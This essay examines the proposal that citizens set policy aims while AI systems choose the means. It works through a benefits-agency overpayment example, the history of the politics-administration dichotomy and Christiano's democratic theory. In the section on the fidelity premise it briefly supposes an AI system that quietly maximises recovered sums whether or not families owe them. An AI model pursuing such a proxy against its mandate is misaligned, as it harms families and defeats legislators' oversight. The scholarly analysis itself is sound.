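# Citizens Choosing Aims While AI Chooses Means

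## What does it mean for citizens to choose aims while AI chooses means?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, flag suspicious claims and answer the public's questions. Under one proposal for keeping such governments democratic, citizens decide what policy should achieve, either by voting directly or through elected representatives, and AI systems work out how to achieve it. Democracies often divide work this way between voters and human experts. For example, voters decide whether a town gets a bridge, and engineers decide how thick the deck must be. The idea predates AI. Woodrow Wilson, a political scientist before he became US president, distinguished politics from administration in 1887, and the philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a division of labor in which citizens set society's aims and officials and experts pursue them. In the AI version, software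 takes over much of the work of those officials and experts.

Suppose a legislature tells a benefits agency to "reduce overpayments", meaning payments above what the law grants the recipient. These can result from fraud, honest mistakes on forms, or the agency's own errors. The agency gives the job to an AI system, which decides whom to check, what evidence to use, and how to recover the money. The legislature voted on the instruction but not on any of these decisions.

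### The terms

An *aim* is a result that citizens or their representatives want policy to bring about, in this case fewer overpayments. The *means* are the rules, instruments and individual decisions by which the agency pursues it, such as a letter asking a particular family to repay. A *constraint* limits what the agency may do in pursuit of an aim, and no gain, however large, justifies an exception. A legislature might, for instance, forbid the agency to take back money that a family needs for food. Aims can also conflict with each other. Checking more households catches more overpayments but delays payments to people who qualify. A *trade-off schedule* specifies how much of one aim may be given up for how much of another. For this agency, it would specify how much extra delay the public accepts for each further sum recovered.

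The instruction has to take numerical form inside the AI system. The *objective function* is the quantity that designers build the system to maximize or minimize, such as the money recovered minus the cost of recovering it. Nobody can observe an overpayment directly before an investigation, so the system relies on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want to know. One possible proxy is the gap between the income a family declared and the income its employer reported. These systems often combine several proxies into a score. A *weight* is a number that sets how much one component counts in the score or the objective function; a designer might make an income gap count for more than a late form. The *threshold* is the score at which the system switches from one decision to another, for example from leaving a family alone to opening an investigation.

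*Discretion* is the freedom a rule leaves to the person or system that applies it. A rule that tells a caseworker to agree on "reasonable" installments leaves her a lot of discretion. Bovens and Zouridis, scholars of public administration, described how civil servants cede their discretion to IT systems. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) draws on their account and adds that agencies now use AI to influence how officials exercise the discretion they still have. For example, a caseworker may rely on a score on her screen even though she is formally free to ignore it.

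### Four degrees of delegation

An agency can let AI choose a little or a lot of the means, and much of the dispute about this division depends on which arrangement people have in mind.

In the mildest arrangement, the AI *advises*. For example, it ranks households by how likely they are to have been overpaid, and a caseworker reads the file and decides whether to investigate. In an August 2026 memo about this kind of use, the US Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not need the stricter risk controls that apply to weightier uses, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The US tax service, the IRS, has AI agents processing customer requests in its appeals office and elsewhere. Salesforce, which sells the agents, says they will not make final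 decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026).

The AI *decides single cases* when its output takes effect without a person judging the case. Officials write the rule and set the threshold. The system applies them, calculates the debt and sends the letter, and a person may look at the file only if the family objects. An agency can end up with this arrangement without announcing it, since a caseworker with a long queue may approve whatever the system recommends.

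The AI goes a step further when it *designs the rules*. It then also chooses the signals, the weights and the threshold, or drafts the repayment policy that will govern every case. People may keep a veto. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo describes a similar arrangement for overseeing AI developers. An AI does the research and proposes the threshold at which a developer must evaluate a system's risks in full, and an accountable human accepts or rejects the proposal.

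At the far end, the AI *plans and acts over a whole program*. Told to reduce overpayments, it chooses the methods, writes the rules, runs the checks, recovers the money, measures the results and revises the plan. It might find that a simpler application form prevents more overpayments than investigations recover, and shift the agency's effort to improving the form. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) propose something close to this in *The Agentic State*, a white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin. Their back-office agents "decide along KPI targets" (key performance indicators, the numbers managers use to judge results) and pass only unusual cases to people, while other agents keep adjusting the rules so that policy hits its targets sooner. *Vision Paper*, a summary of a later version of the proposal, mentions a permit agent whose task is to approve 90% of construction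 applications within ten days while rigorously enforcing zoning and climate standards. Quick approval is the aim there, and the standards are constraints. Ilves and colleagues largely leave aside AI's effect on politics, and in their proposal leaders steer by the results. For citizens to choose the aims, the targets would have to come from the public.

### How much governments use AI now

The United States publishes a yearly inventory of AI uses in its federal agencies. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts growth over 2024 at 69%, with 41 agencies reporting, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%, with 56 agencies. Most of the difference in growth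 comes from the 2024 count, which is 1,757 in Government Executive's article and about 2,130 as implied by Brookings' percentages.

Neither figure measures growth in actual use very well. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory includes pilots, projects not yet deployed, and retired uses, which make up about 9% of entries. It excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies also don't have to list many ordinary commercial products individually; they only have to certify that such uses exist, according to *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) from OMB, the White House budget office that compiles the inventory.

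The high-impact label is more informative about delegation, because it depends on something like the line between advising and deciding. The Biden administration required agencies to flag a use that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed this to uses that form "the principal basis" for one. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost their flag, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In over half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form the principal basis of a decision. Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category for those presumed high-impact but found not to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policies, told FedScoop that the test is hard to apply because such systems usually inform a human who then acts. It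 is much easier to establish whether an AI took part in a decision than whether its output was the main basis for it.

The test leaves agencies room for judgment, as a case close to the benefits example shows. The Small Business Administration ran a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans and did not list it in the inventory. Its inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The inventory does include benefits work, since 17 of the Social Security Administration's listed uses, about half, support service delivery and benefits processing. So 445 is better read as the number of uses that agencies accept as high-impact than as the number in which AI output decides the outcome. The public record is incomplete even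 for these uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency limits the risks.

Whether AI should design rules and run programs has become a practical question because AI agents can take an aim, break it into smaller tasks and carry these out over long periods with little supervision. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues use roughly this definition in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*. They add that an agent makes small discretionary choices even when it only compiles evidence for a policy document, because it must select what to include and how to present it. They searched more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks, the standard tests of what such systems can do, for a benchmark that used realistic public-sector tasks, linked those tasks into whole processes and reported cost and fairness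 along with performance, but found none that met all the criteria. An agency that wants to know whether an agent can run part of a program therefore has little published testing to go on.

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The first four agents, launched that May, cover procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, and Dubai Protocol Department's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) mostly describes them as assisting staff. This is not a case of citizens choosing aims, since the program follows the President's directives. But it shows that a government can adopt the upper degrees of delegation as policy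 while its working systems remain at the lower ones.

Elsewhere the pressure comes from staffing. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programs and security at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop to check what the AI does is "untenable" because the resources are gone. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, also reports that Rojas said agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where the agency has a good risk management framework and monitors its networks continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection at the same event wanted to keep people in the loop. Rojas was talking about IT work, not benefits, but an agency that loses caseworkers faces the same temptation to let the AI's advice become the decision.

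### The argument in five premises

According to the argument for this division, AI can choose the means without taking from citizens any authority they are owed in a democracy. The argument depends on five premises.

1. Citizens have *equal authority over aims*. Each has as much right as any other to decide what policy should achieve, and expertise earns nobody a larger share. A statistician may know far more than her neighbor about why overpayments happen. On whether reducing them matters more than paying people quickly, her vote counts the same as his.

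2. *Separability* is the premise that citizens can settle aims before anyone has settled the means. They can know that they want fewer overpayments, and how much they want this compared with other things, without first seeing a list of investigation methods. This gives the division its order of work: the public decides, and then the AI starts.

3. *Neutrality* is the premise that choosing means to a settled aim takes only facts, and no further value judgments. Once the legislature has stated its aim and its constraints, the question of which households to check resembles the question of which road is shortest, and a better-informed chooser will simply answer it better. How much this premise has to cover depends on the degree of delegation. If officials write the rules and the AI applies them, it concerns only the application. If the AI runs the program, it concerns every weight and threshold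 as well as the choice between investigations and simpler forms.

4. *Indifference* is the premise that citizens have no claim over the means beyond how well these serve the aims and respect the constraints. A family whose case the agency handled correctly, within every limit the legislature set, has no remaining complaint that software picked the method or that nobody asked the public about it. Anything citizens do care about in the way an agency treats people belongs, on this view, among the aims or the constraints, and they should put it there.

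5. *Fidelity* has two parts: whoever chooses the means pursues the aims as set, and citizens can tell whether this is so. An AI system that quietly maximized the sums it recovered, whether or not the families owed them, would fail the first part. A system that recovered only true debts, but whose workings nobody outside the agency could check, would fail the second. Caputo's term "scrutability" comes near to this second part. It covers whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind an official decision, and whether they can identify who is responsible for it.

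## Where did the separation of politics from administration come from, and why was it rejected?

Most of these premises predate AI. They belong to the *politics-administration dichotomy*, a doctrine about human officials under which politics decides what government does and administration only carries it out. American reformers developed it in the late nineteenth century to fight corruption, and by the 1950s most scholars of public administration had given it up. Some of their objections concern weaknesses of human officials that software might not share, but others concern the work itself and would apply to AI too.

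### Patronage and Wilson's answer

For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won an American election handed out government jobs to its supporters. *The politics-administration dichotomy* (Overeem, 2010) traces this "spoils system" to Andrew Jackson's presidency. In 1881 Charles Guiteau, who had failed to get a government job, fatally shot President James Garfield. Congress responded in 1883 with the Pendleton Act, which set up the country's first merit-based civil service, according to Harding University's lecture notes *Woodrow Wilson*.

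Wilson's *The Study of Administration* appeared four years later, when he was teaching political science at Bryn Mawr College. He thought better rules for appointing officials were only a beginning, because the work of government had changed too. Governments now ran large postal services, supervised railroads and faced corporations larger than any that earlier rulers had dealt with. He complained that Americans had spent a century framing constitutions and arguing over them, and had neglected to learn how to run one. In his view, Prussia and France administered better because absolute rulers had organized their bureaucracies before ordinary people had any say.

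Wilson had to explain how a democracy could safely borrow its methods from monarchies. He did so by separating the methods from the politics, writing that "Administrative questions are not political questions." Politics sets the tasks, he argued, but should not meddle with the offices that perform them. If he saw a murderous man sharpening a knife cleverly, he could copy the technique without copying the intention to kill. In the same way, an American could learn office management from a king's servant and remain a republican. This is an early form of the neutrality premise, since it assumes that a method is equally good for any aim. The assumption holds for sharpening knives, but it holds less well for a system that records every subject's movements, which suits a king who fears his people much better than it suits a republic.

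Wilson drew the line between "general plans and special means", and he expected the administrator to have a will of his own in choosing the means rather than follow instructions mechanically. He also asked for "large powers and unhampered discretion", because he thought the public would know whom to blame for a decision made by one head of department but not for one shared among many officials. He expected an official who could keep his post only through open and honest success to grow more careful as his power increased.

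This safeguard depends on the official being a human who wants to keep his job and is affected by praise and blame. An AI system that runs a benefits program has no career to lose. Wilson's case for wide discretion would therefore apply only to the person who heads the agency, and only if that person really controls what the system does.

Wilson wanted citizens to act as an "authoritative critic". He thought Americans tried to do too much by voting, and he compared self-government to housekeeping, in which the head of the household need not cook the dinner but must trust the cook with the fires and the ovens. He called public supervision of the daily choice of means "a clumsy nuisance". But he wanted public criticism to superintend the larger questions of policy "alike in politics and administration", which gives citizens more say over how agencies work in general than the indifference premise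 does. Some of his reasons for keeping the public at a distance are also hard to reconcile with equal authority over aims. He described most voters as unphilosophical and prejudiced, and he counted the country's ethnic mix among the obstacles to reform.

### Goodnow's two functions and Weber's two kinds of responsibility

Frank Goodnow, who founded the study of administrative law in the United States, gave the doctrine a more exact form in his book *Politics and Administration* (1900). He argued that every government expresses the will of the state, which he called politics, and executes that will, which he called administration. These functions do not match particular departments. As Overeem explains, Goodnow thought the executive expresses the state's will when it issues detailed rules and executes that will when it carries them out. A benefits agency, for example, engages in politics in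 Goodnow's sense when it defines what counts as income, and in administration when it applies the definition to a family.

Goodnow held that popular government requires the execution of the state's will to be subordinate to its expression, because it is easier to make a legislature represent the people than to make an agency do so. Yet he wanted politicians to control only the purely executive part of administration, and he wanted inspectors, election officers, statisticians and technical staff to work free of them. A minister who can instruct the statisticians, for example, can make a failing program look successful. An AI system that runs a whole program would do both kinds of work. It would recover overpayments, which Goodnow would have put under political direction, and also measure how well the recovery went, which he would have kept independent.

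Wilson and Goodnow wanted to protect administration from politicians, but the German sociologist Max Weber, writing in 1918 and 1919, made the distinction to protect politics from officials. He believed that Bismarck's departure had left Germany without real political leadership, and that officials had filled the gap. He called this *Beamtenherrschaft*, the domination of government by its officials, and thought that bureaucracies inherently tended to take over the setting of goals, a task for which they were unsuited.

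In Weber's account, a politician takes sides and fights, while an official administers impartially. If an official thinks an order is wrong, he should say so, and if his superior insists, he should carry it out as well as he can. Weber regarded this as the official's honor. A politician who behaved the same way would deserve contempt, because a politician must take personal responsibility for a cause. Weber didn't think officials' work was routine, and he acknowledged that even a purely technical question at the bottom of the hierarchy could become politically important. He therefore distinguished the two roles mainly by the kind of responsibility that came with each, rather than by sorting questions into political and administrative ones.

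Overeem warns against reading Weber as a champion of democracy, since Weber cared more about giving strong leaders room to act than about citizens' freedom. Democrats can still use Weber's worry that anyone who does the detailed work of government day after day can end up setting its goals, intentionally or not. This could happen with an AI system as easily as with a ministry. Weber's remedy is harder to apply to AI because it relies on an official who understands the order, judges it and objects before obeying. An AI system can obey, but whether it objects, and whether anyone with authority hears the objection, depends on how people have designed the system and the office around it.

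### Did Wilson hold the strict dichotomy?

Later writers often wrongly attribute to Wilson the very strict view that politicians make all the decisions and administrators carry them out without judgment. His remarks on discretion contradict this. Scholars dispute whether he separated politics from administration at all.

The American public administration scholars Paul Van Riper and James Svara have argued that the doctrine's supposed founders did not really hold it. Svara calls the story of the doctrine's founding role a "creation myth" and regards its strict version as an aberration of the 1920s and 1930s. Van Riper pointed out that scholars barely noticed Wilson's essay for decades. The first scholarly reference to it was in a 1926 textbook, and comments remained rare until the 1950s. Richard Stillman found that Wilson wavered between separating administration from politics and joining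 them. Wilson thought the essay "too slight". Although he defined administration in 1887 as the execution of law, in lectures in the 1890s he described it as an indirect but constant source of law. *Woodrow Wilson's Retreat*, a Wilson Quarterly summary of work by the historian Clements, reports that Wilson as president had second thoughts about the expansion of administrative power he had once urged.

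Overeem replies that an essay can state a doctrine clearly enough without having had much influence. He also finds the same idea elsewhere in Wilson's work. In *Congressional Government* (1885), Wilson asked for a sharp line between political and non-political officers, and in the 1890s he was still separating offices of policy from "offices of administration proper". Overeem thinks the essay is ambiguous because Wilson wanted to keep one kind of politics, party patronage, out of administration while letting in another, democratic control. On this reading, Wilson had no objection to officials shaping policy.

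Wilson's essay supports most of this, since it puts administration outside party strife and gives officials a large share in choosing how to govern. The phrase about offices of policy fits less well. Overeem treats it as a small change of wording, but it suggests Wilson sometimes drew the line between policy and administration, where his critics later placed it.

### Discretion and the problem of control

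The first criticisms of the separation concerned officials' discretion. In 1933 Luther Gulick, an American expert on administration, argued that any government employee who has discretion is "by circumstances compelled to determine policy". Rules leave gaps that officials fill many times a day, and what the public experiences as policy is partly the sum of these small decisions. Gulick still favored dividing work between politicians and officials, but only because specialization seemed to give better results. He no longer regarded the division as a principle of government. Overeem points out that the subject had changed. Wilson had mainly wanted to keep party politics out of administration, whereas Gulick and many who followed him asked whether administration could be kept apart from policy.

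If officials inevitably make policy, someone has to make sure they make it responsibly. The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer disagreed in 1940 and 1941 about how. Friedrich argued that legislators cannot foresee the new and technical problems officials face, and that the threat of punishment does little to produce good decisions. Responsible officials, in his view, pay attention to technical knowledge and public sentiment, and colleagues with the same expertise can judge whether they have done so. Much of the control therefore has to come from within, through professional standards and a sense of duty.

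Finer thought this was dangerous. He argued that being responsible means answering to someone else who can correct or dismiss you. An official may feel deeply responsible and still do something the public never wanted. Finer wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible. The two men also disagreed about how far politics and administration overlap. Friedrich described them as closely linked aspects of one process, with "probably more politics" in making policy and more administration in carrying it out. Finer called this "a delicious understatement".

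Friedrich's description of the problem applies to any delegate, including an AI system, because a legislature cannot foresee every problem the delegate will face. His solution, however, relies on human officials who have gone through professional training, care what their colleagues think and can feel ashamed. Engineers can train an AI system to follow professional norms, but somebody else then has to check whether it does, so the control comes from outside, as Finer wanted.

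Finer's demand applies to any delegate too, and it is close to the fidelity premise. AI could make it easier to meet, because an agency can give a system far more detailed instructions than any caseworker could remember and can record every step it takes. But these records help representatives only if they, or people working for them, can understand the records and have time to read them. Otherwise whoever writes the instructions directs the system, and elected representatives have little control over it even if they approve thousands of settings they have never examined.

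### Facts, values and efficiency

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon tried to replace the old line between politics and administration. He saw that officials at every level make decisions, so politics could not be defined as deciding and administration as doing. He thought Goodnow had come "perilously close" to this mistake. Simon instead distinguished two kinds of premise within decisions. A factual premise describes the world or predicts the results of an action, and evidence can show it to be false. A value premise states what people ought to pursue, and evidence alone cannot settle it.

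Suppose a benefits agency decides to check every household whose declared income differs from its employer's report. The decision rests partly on the factual premise that such checks find more overpayments than random checks do, which the agency can test. It also assumes that recovering the money justifies a week's delay for honest claimants, and no experiment can establish this value premise. In Simon's view, a democracy should settle value premises through its elected institutions, since nobody has a scientific method for settling them, while experts are best placed to judge factual ones. An administrative decision is then correct if it follows from the values the official has received and from true beliefs about the facts.

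This is very close to the proposal for AI. If citizens supplied every value premise and the system only worked out the facts, the neutrality premise would be true. But supplying them all is hard. Simon granted that legislatures often state their aims incompletely, so officials have to make value judgments. He also granted that people cannot fully separate means from ends, which Charles Lindblom later made central to his case against comprehensive planning. Simon's answer was to keep officials accountable for their value judgments.

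Dwight Waldo attacked the doctrine on different grounds in *The Administrative State* (1948). He described an orthodoxy that American scholars had developed before the Second World War. It combined the separation of politics from administration with a belief in scientific management and the assumption that true democracy and true efficiency were the same, or at least compatible. Under this orthodoxy, efficiency was the one value that experts could pursue without taking a political position.

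Waldo argued that efficiency is always relative to a purpose. A rifle is more efficient than a bag of meal for killing a bear, but the bag of meal is more efficient for keeping the bear alive. Efficiency compares what a method achieves with what it uses up, and somebody has to choose what to count on each side. An agency might rank its methods of recovering overpayments by dollars recovered per dollar spent. That measure includes the agency's wages and postage but leaves out the days that families spend looking for old payslips. If the agency adds those days, a different method may come first, and facts about overpayments can't settle whether it should add them.

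This objection would apply even to a perfectly informed and incorruptible delegate. If anything, it becomes harder to avoid when designers have to write down the objective function, because they may take over discretion that caseworkers once exercised over each family. Waldo accepted that efficiency could serve as a technical standard where people already agree on the purpose and the work is routine. The neutrality premise is therefore safest for narrow tasks such as sorting mail.

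Simon and Waldo argued with each other in the *American Political Science Review* in 1952. Waldo denied that experts could be left to make purely factual decisions, because he thought no such decisions existed. To decide is to choose between alternatives, and choosing brings in values. Simon answered that he had never claimed decisions could be purely factual, only that their premises were of two kinds, factual and value. He also complained that Waldo's writing was too loose and literary for serious political theory.

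Simon was right on the logical point, since people can distinguish facts from values even if they always find them together. But Waldo's point is a more serious problem for the division of labor. If every decision contains both factual and value premises, a legislature cannot keep control of values by making some decisions itself and delegating the rest. It would have to supply the values for each decision it delegates. In the benefits case, the agency would need instructions about delay, families' time and errors for every choice that affects any of them. Distinguishing facts from values identifies what citizens would need to provide, but it doesn't show that they can provide it.

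Waldo's concern about hidden values has lasted beyond his argument with Simon. *The Bureaucratic Mentality in Democratic Theory and Contemporary Democracy* (Hudson, 2016) treats bureaucracy as a way of thinking as well as a type of organization. This way of thinking involves applying technical knowledge with a claim to objectivity, and Hudson argues that it obscures the values and interests behind decisions that officials present as neutral. Because she defines bureaucracy by its thinking, her criticism would still apply to an agency that replaced its whole staff with software.

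### Administration as policy and as power

Two more attacks came in 1949. Paul Appleby's *Policy and Administration* reflects his experience as a senior official in the US Agriculture Department and the Budget Bureau. He argued that the distinction depends on a person's place in the hierarchy, because people regard whatever their own level or a higher one decides as policy, and whatever they can leave to a lower level as administration. The size of the income gap that triggers an investigation is policy to a caseworker but a technical detail to the minister, and an observer outside the agency sees that it is both. An issue also moves up the hierarchy as it becomes more controversial, so it can change from administration to policy while its content stays the same.

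Appleby did keep one boundary. He thought administrators should handle political questions until the parties start to fight over them, and then leave them to politicians.

His argument about levels applies to any delegate, and it fits an AI system's threshold as well as a written rule. Moving controversial issues up the hierarchy depends much more on people, because someone has to notice that an issue has become contentious and pass it on. A caseworker who hears the same complaint from twenty families may tell her manager that something is wrong with the rule. A system that sends letters without reading the replies would miss this, unless its designers had it look for such patterns. An agency that replaces caseworkers can therefore lose this warning without anyone deciding to give it up.

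Norton Long argued in "Power and Administration" that an agency cannot achieve much with legal authority alone, and that American parties were too loosely organized to give it a clear mandate and reliable backing. To survive, it has to find support among legislators, interest groups and the people it serves, and it adapts its programs to keep that support. On this account, agencies take part in the bargaining that produces their aims, rather than simply receiving them from politicians.

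This is largely a criticism of human organizations. Software doesn't need support in Congress, but the agency that uses it needs a budget, and a company that sells it wants the contract renewed. If either can influence the settings, the pressure Long described can reach the system through them. An agency that has to justify its budget with recovered money, for example, has a reason to prefer a low threshold for investigations, whatever the legislature intended.

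Long went further and objected to the ideal itself. He wrote in 1952 that the dichotomy made administration like Aristotle's slave, able to take in the commands of reason but unable to reason. He was glad that American officials were not a neutral instrument "available to Nazi and democrat alike". Other critics cited Adolf Eichmann as the obedient bureaucrat who hides behind his orders. Overeem objects that this blames an institutional arrangement for what individuals chose to do, and that Nazi Germany is a poor example of the dichotomy. *Public administration and politics* (Overeem, 2021) adds that Hitler's regime politicized its bureaucracy to an extreme degree, which no serious defender of the doctrine has recommended.

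The objection is fair as history, but Long's point about instruments doesn't depend on the German example, and it applies more strongly to software than it did to civil servants. Weber's official obeys in the end, but he may resign, talk to a journalist or refuse an order that is plainly criminal. A government that wants to abuse its benefits system needs many such people to cooperate, and it would need fewer if AI systems did their work. Officials can also use their power to obstruct an elected government that is acting within the law, so a democrat has some reason to welcome a more obedient delegate. But obedience protects citizens only as long as the people giving the orders respect the constraints.

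### What scholars kept

Waldo later recalled that by the 1950s it was common to call the dichotomy an "outworn if not ludicrous creed". Systematic research from the 1970s onward added evidence of how closely politicians and senior officials work together. In 2008 Demir and Nyhan studied American local governments in which an elected council appoints a professional manager, and found no satisfactory support for the dichotomy. But the idea survives among practitioners. Maynard-Moody and Kelly analyzed 54 stories that public managers told about their dealings with elected officials. They called the dichotomy intellectually untenable, but concluded that it guided managers' behavior and helped make their organizations seem legitimate.

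Svara proposed a replacement called *complementarity*, in which elected officials and administrators depend on each other and have distinct but overlapping roles. Politicians remain supreme, but each side influences the other "in both policymaking and administration", in the definition Overeem quotes. For example, a benefits official who knows that most overpayments come from a confusing form should tell the legislature, which may then decide it would rather have a simpler form than more investigations. A legislator who learns how the agency treats families may properly address its methods.

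Complementarity describes real governments better than the strict dichotomy does, but it sets less clear limits. Political supremacy and mutual influence can conflict, and the definition sets no threshold for too much influence. Complementarity also fits poorly with the proposal that citizens choose the aims and AI chooses the means. An AI system that takes over the official's role will also advise the public on which aims to choose. That advice may be useful, especially when the system has more information about overpayments than anyone else. But citizens who rely on one system for both advice and execution would find it hard to tell whether the aims are still their own.

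Overeem defends a moderate form of the older doctrine. He argues that most critics attacked a distorted version, in which administrators have no part in policy. He doesn't think that discretion refutes the dichotomy. He borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only as an area left open by a surrounding belt of restriction. If officials have discretion, someone else must have set its limits, and in modern governments this is typically a political authority. So discretion presupposes that administration is subordinate to politics.

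Overeem also argues that the founders meant the dichotomy as a norm, and that evidence about how officials behave cannot refute a claim about how they should behave. The logic is correct, but it gives the dichotomy limited protection. If officials cannot do their work without making policy, a norm against making it is useless, and Overeem himself says that norms out of touch with reality serve no purpose. His own version avoids this problem because it is less strict. Officials may shape policy within limits set by political authorities, but they stay out of party politics, and politicians do not use their offices for party purposes. Montjoy and Watson had proposed a similar reading, which Svara rejected because he thought that a dichotomy had to exclude administrators from policy as well. Overeem (2008), in *Beyond heterodoxy*, finds that Waldo's later writings were more ambivalent about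 the doctrine than his attack of 1948.

Partisan neutrality is worth keeping, and it applies to any delegate. A government could tune an AI system to investigate fewer households in districts that voted for it, just as a party boss could once have given the inspector's job to a friend. Outsiders with access to the system's decisions could test for this. But partisan neutrality is a much weaker condition than the neutrality premise. An agency can treat supporters of every party alike and still decide, without asking anyone, that a family's lost days do not count. Overeem accepts that professional and moral norms, along with practical wisdom, should guide officials within their discretion, so his defense does not support the idea that choosing means takes only facts.

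In *Public Administration and Democracy*, Bertelli and Schwartz accept that administration involves values and ask which ones should guide it. Their "complementarity principle", which differs from Svara's model, is that an agency's structure and procedures should reinforce the democratic values of the political system it serves. They discuss Louis Hector, who resigned in 1959 from the Civil Aeronautics Board, the independent commission that regulated American airlines. Hector complained that the board's structure prevented it from making clear policy. Bertelli and Schwartz think the more basic problem was that the board's independence weakened the accountability of elected representatives, and that its adversarial procedures for deciding airline routes limited the range of interests that could take part. If they are right, the choice between caseworkers and an AI system is a choice about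 democratic values, even when both would recover the same amount of money.

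## How can citizens rule if someone else chooses the means?

Waldo and Appleby showed that agencies routinely settle political questions, but no country could have every citizen help decide every case. People have jobs and families, and few will learn how an agency matches payroll records to benefit claims. Plato thought this counted against democracy, because good government needs specialists and equal power seems to leave no special place for them. Thomas Christiano proposed an answer in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and revised it in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015). He argues that citizens can rule as equals over a government full of specialists if they choose its aims. He had human specialists in mind, but his conditions can also be used to test AI systems that take over their work.

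### Why nobody gets a larger say over aims

Christiano starts from the premise that people expect the state to secure justice and public goods but disagree widely about what justice requires. Each person also judges from limited experience. Someone who has never waited for a benefit payment, for example, will probably underestimate how much harm a late one does. Since people tend to understand their own interests best, their errors tend to favor themselves. Someone excluded from a decision therefore has good reason to expect the others to neglect her interests, even if they mean well.

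Voters cannot settle such a disagreement by consulting the correct theory of justice, because they disagree about which theory is correct. But they can share power equally while they argue. Christiano calls the ideal behind this *public equality*, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can see for themselves, even when they lose the vote. The philosopher Richard Arneson has suggested that an autocrat who brought about just outcomes would satisfy this ideal too. Christiano answers that people without a vote would have no grounds for thinking the autocrat had counted their interests equally.

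Christiano accepts that some people think about justice better than others, and that a voter may sensibly take advice from someone wiser than herself. But a society with many different outlooks has no public standard for identifying the wise, because any test of moral competence would rest on disputed values. If a state gave extra votes to people who passed such a test, as John Stuart Mill wanted to do for the educated, everyone else would suspect the state of favoring those people's interests.

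The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a system gave advice on justice that many people found impressive. To give its judgment more weight than the voters', officials would have to certify that its values were better, but nobody has a public standard for judging that. Individual voters could still ask it for advice, as they might ask a priest or a newspaper columnist.

Christiano thinks expertise about means is different, and for many questions he is clearly right, since voters of every party accept an engineer's calculations about a bridge. But the difference is one of degree. Economists who study benefits disagree more than bridge engineers do, sometimes along political lines, so the public standard for their expertise is weaker. Christiano partly allows for this by arguing that the development of expert knowledge has to respond to society's varied interests, which gives citizens a part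 in shaping it as well.

### What the driver's seat requires

Christiano says the citizen's role must leave citizens "in the driver's seat" without taking so much effort that they have to neglect their work and families. He thinks choosing aims meets both requirements, as long as the aims are reasonably definite, citizens also decide the trade-offs, and everyone else faithfully pursues those choices as well as they can.

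In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) describes a determinate aim as one definite enough to guide policy. The instruction "reduce overpayments" would not qualify, because it doesn't specify how much of other aims to give up, so the agency would have to decide. Citizens also choose procedural values such as rights, and therefore the constraints on the means. They may not choose aims that conflict with the equality that justifies democracy. Christiano thinks this equality also requires liberal rights and a basic economic minimum, and that a law violating this equality loses its democratic authority. On this view, a majority could not authorize an AI system to collect debts by pushing families below the minimum.

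Majority voting does not always produce a consistent ranking of aims. One majority may prefer faster payments to stricter checks, another may prefer stricter checks to lower administrative costs, and a third may prefer lower costs to faster payments. Christiano isn't troubled by such cycles because he thinks democracy is meant to distribute power equally, not to reveal a single collective will. Citizens have to resolve a cycle through a process that treats them equally. This is more urgent with an AI system. A caseworker can work with inconsistent priorities, but the system's designers have to put some ranking into the objective function, so they will choose one if the public hasn't.

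*Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998), a conference paper that draws on Christiano's book, concludes that citizens need only a general capacity to understand policies and institutions, not specialist knowledge. It borrows Aristotle's point that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does. Similarly, a family can judge a benefits system without knowing how the software works. But a resident can only judge a house once it is built, so the comparison suggests that citizens learn some of what they want from seeing results. The philosopher Henry Richardson raises a more general objection, that people often cannot settle their aims until they know the means.

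### Four safeguards, with an AI as the expert

These conditions don't require whoever pursues the aims to be human. The harder question is what makes experts pursue the aims faithfully, since they may have their own goals and citizens cannot check most of their work. In a 2012 article, Christiano named four mechanisms that keep experts faithful and the quality of decisions high. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija 2015) describes them in detail.

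One reason citizens may trust experts to serve their aims is *solidarity*. People with similar backgrounds who think alike may be motivated to support each other's aims. A farmer may trust an economist who works for the farmers' party because they want much the same things, although he can't follow her models. Her commitments are good evidence of how she will act partly because she had them before the party hired her. An AI system has no such history. Developers can train it to express any party's commitments, and with different instructions it may express the opposite ones to another customer. Citizens could still have solidarity with the people who run a system, such as a union that uses one to check how an agency treats its members. They would then be trusting the union, and should trust the system only as far as the union's staff can control it.

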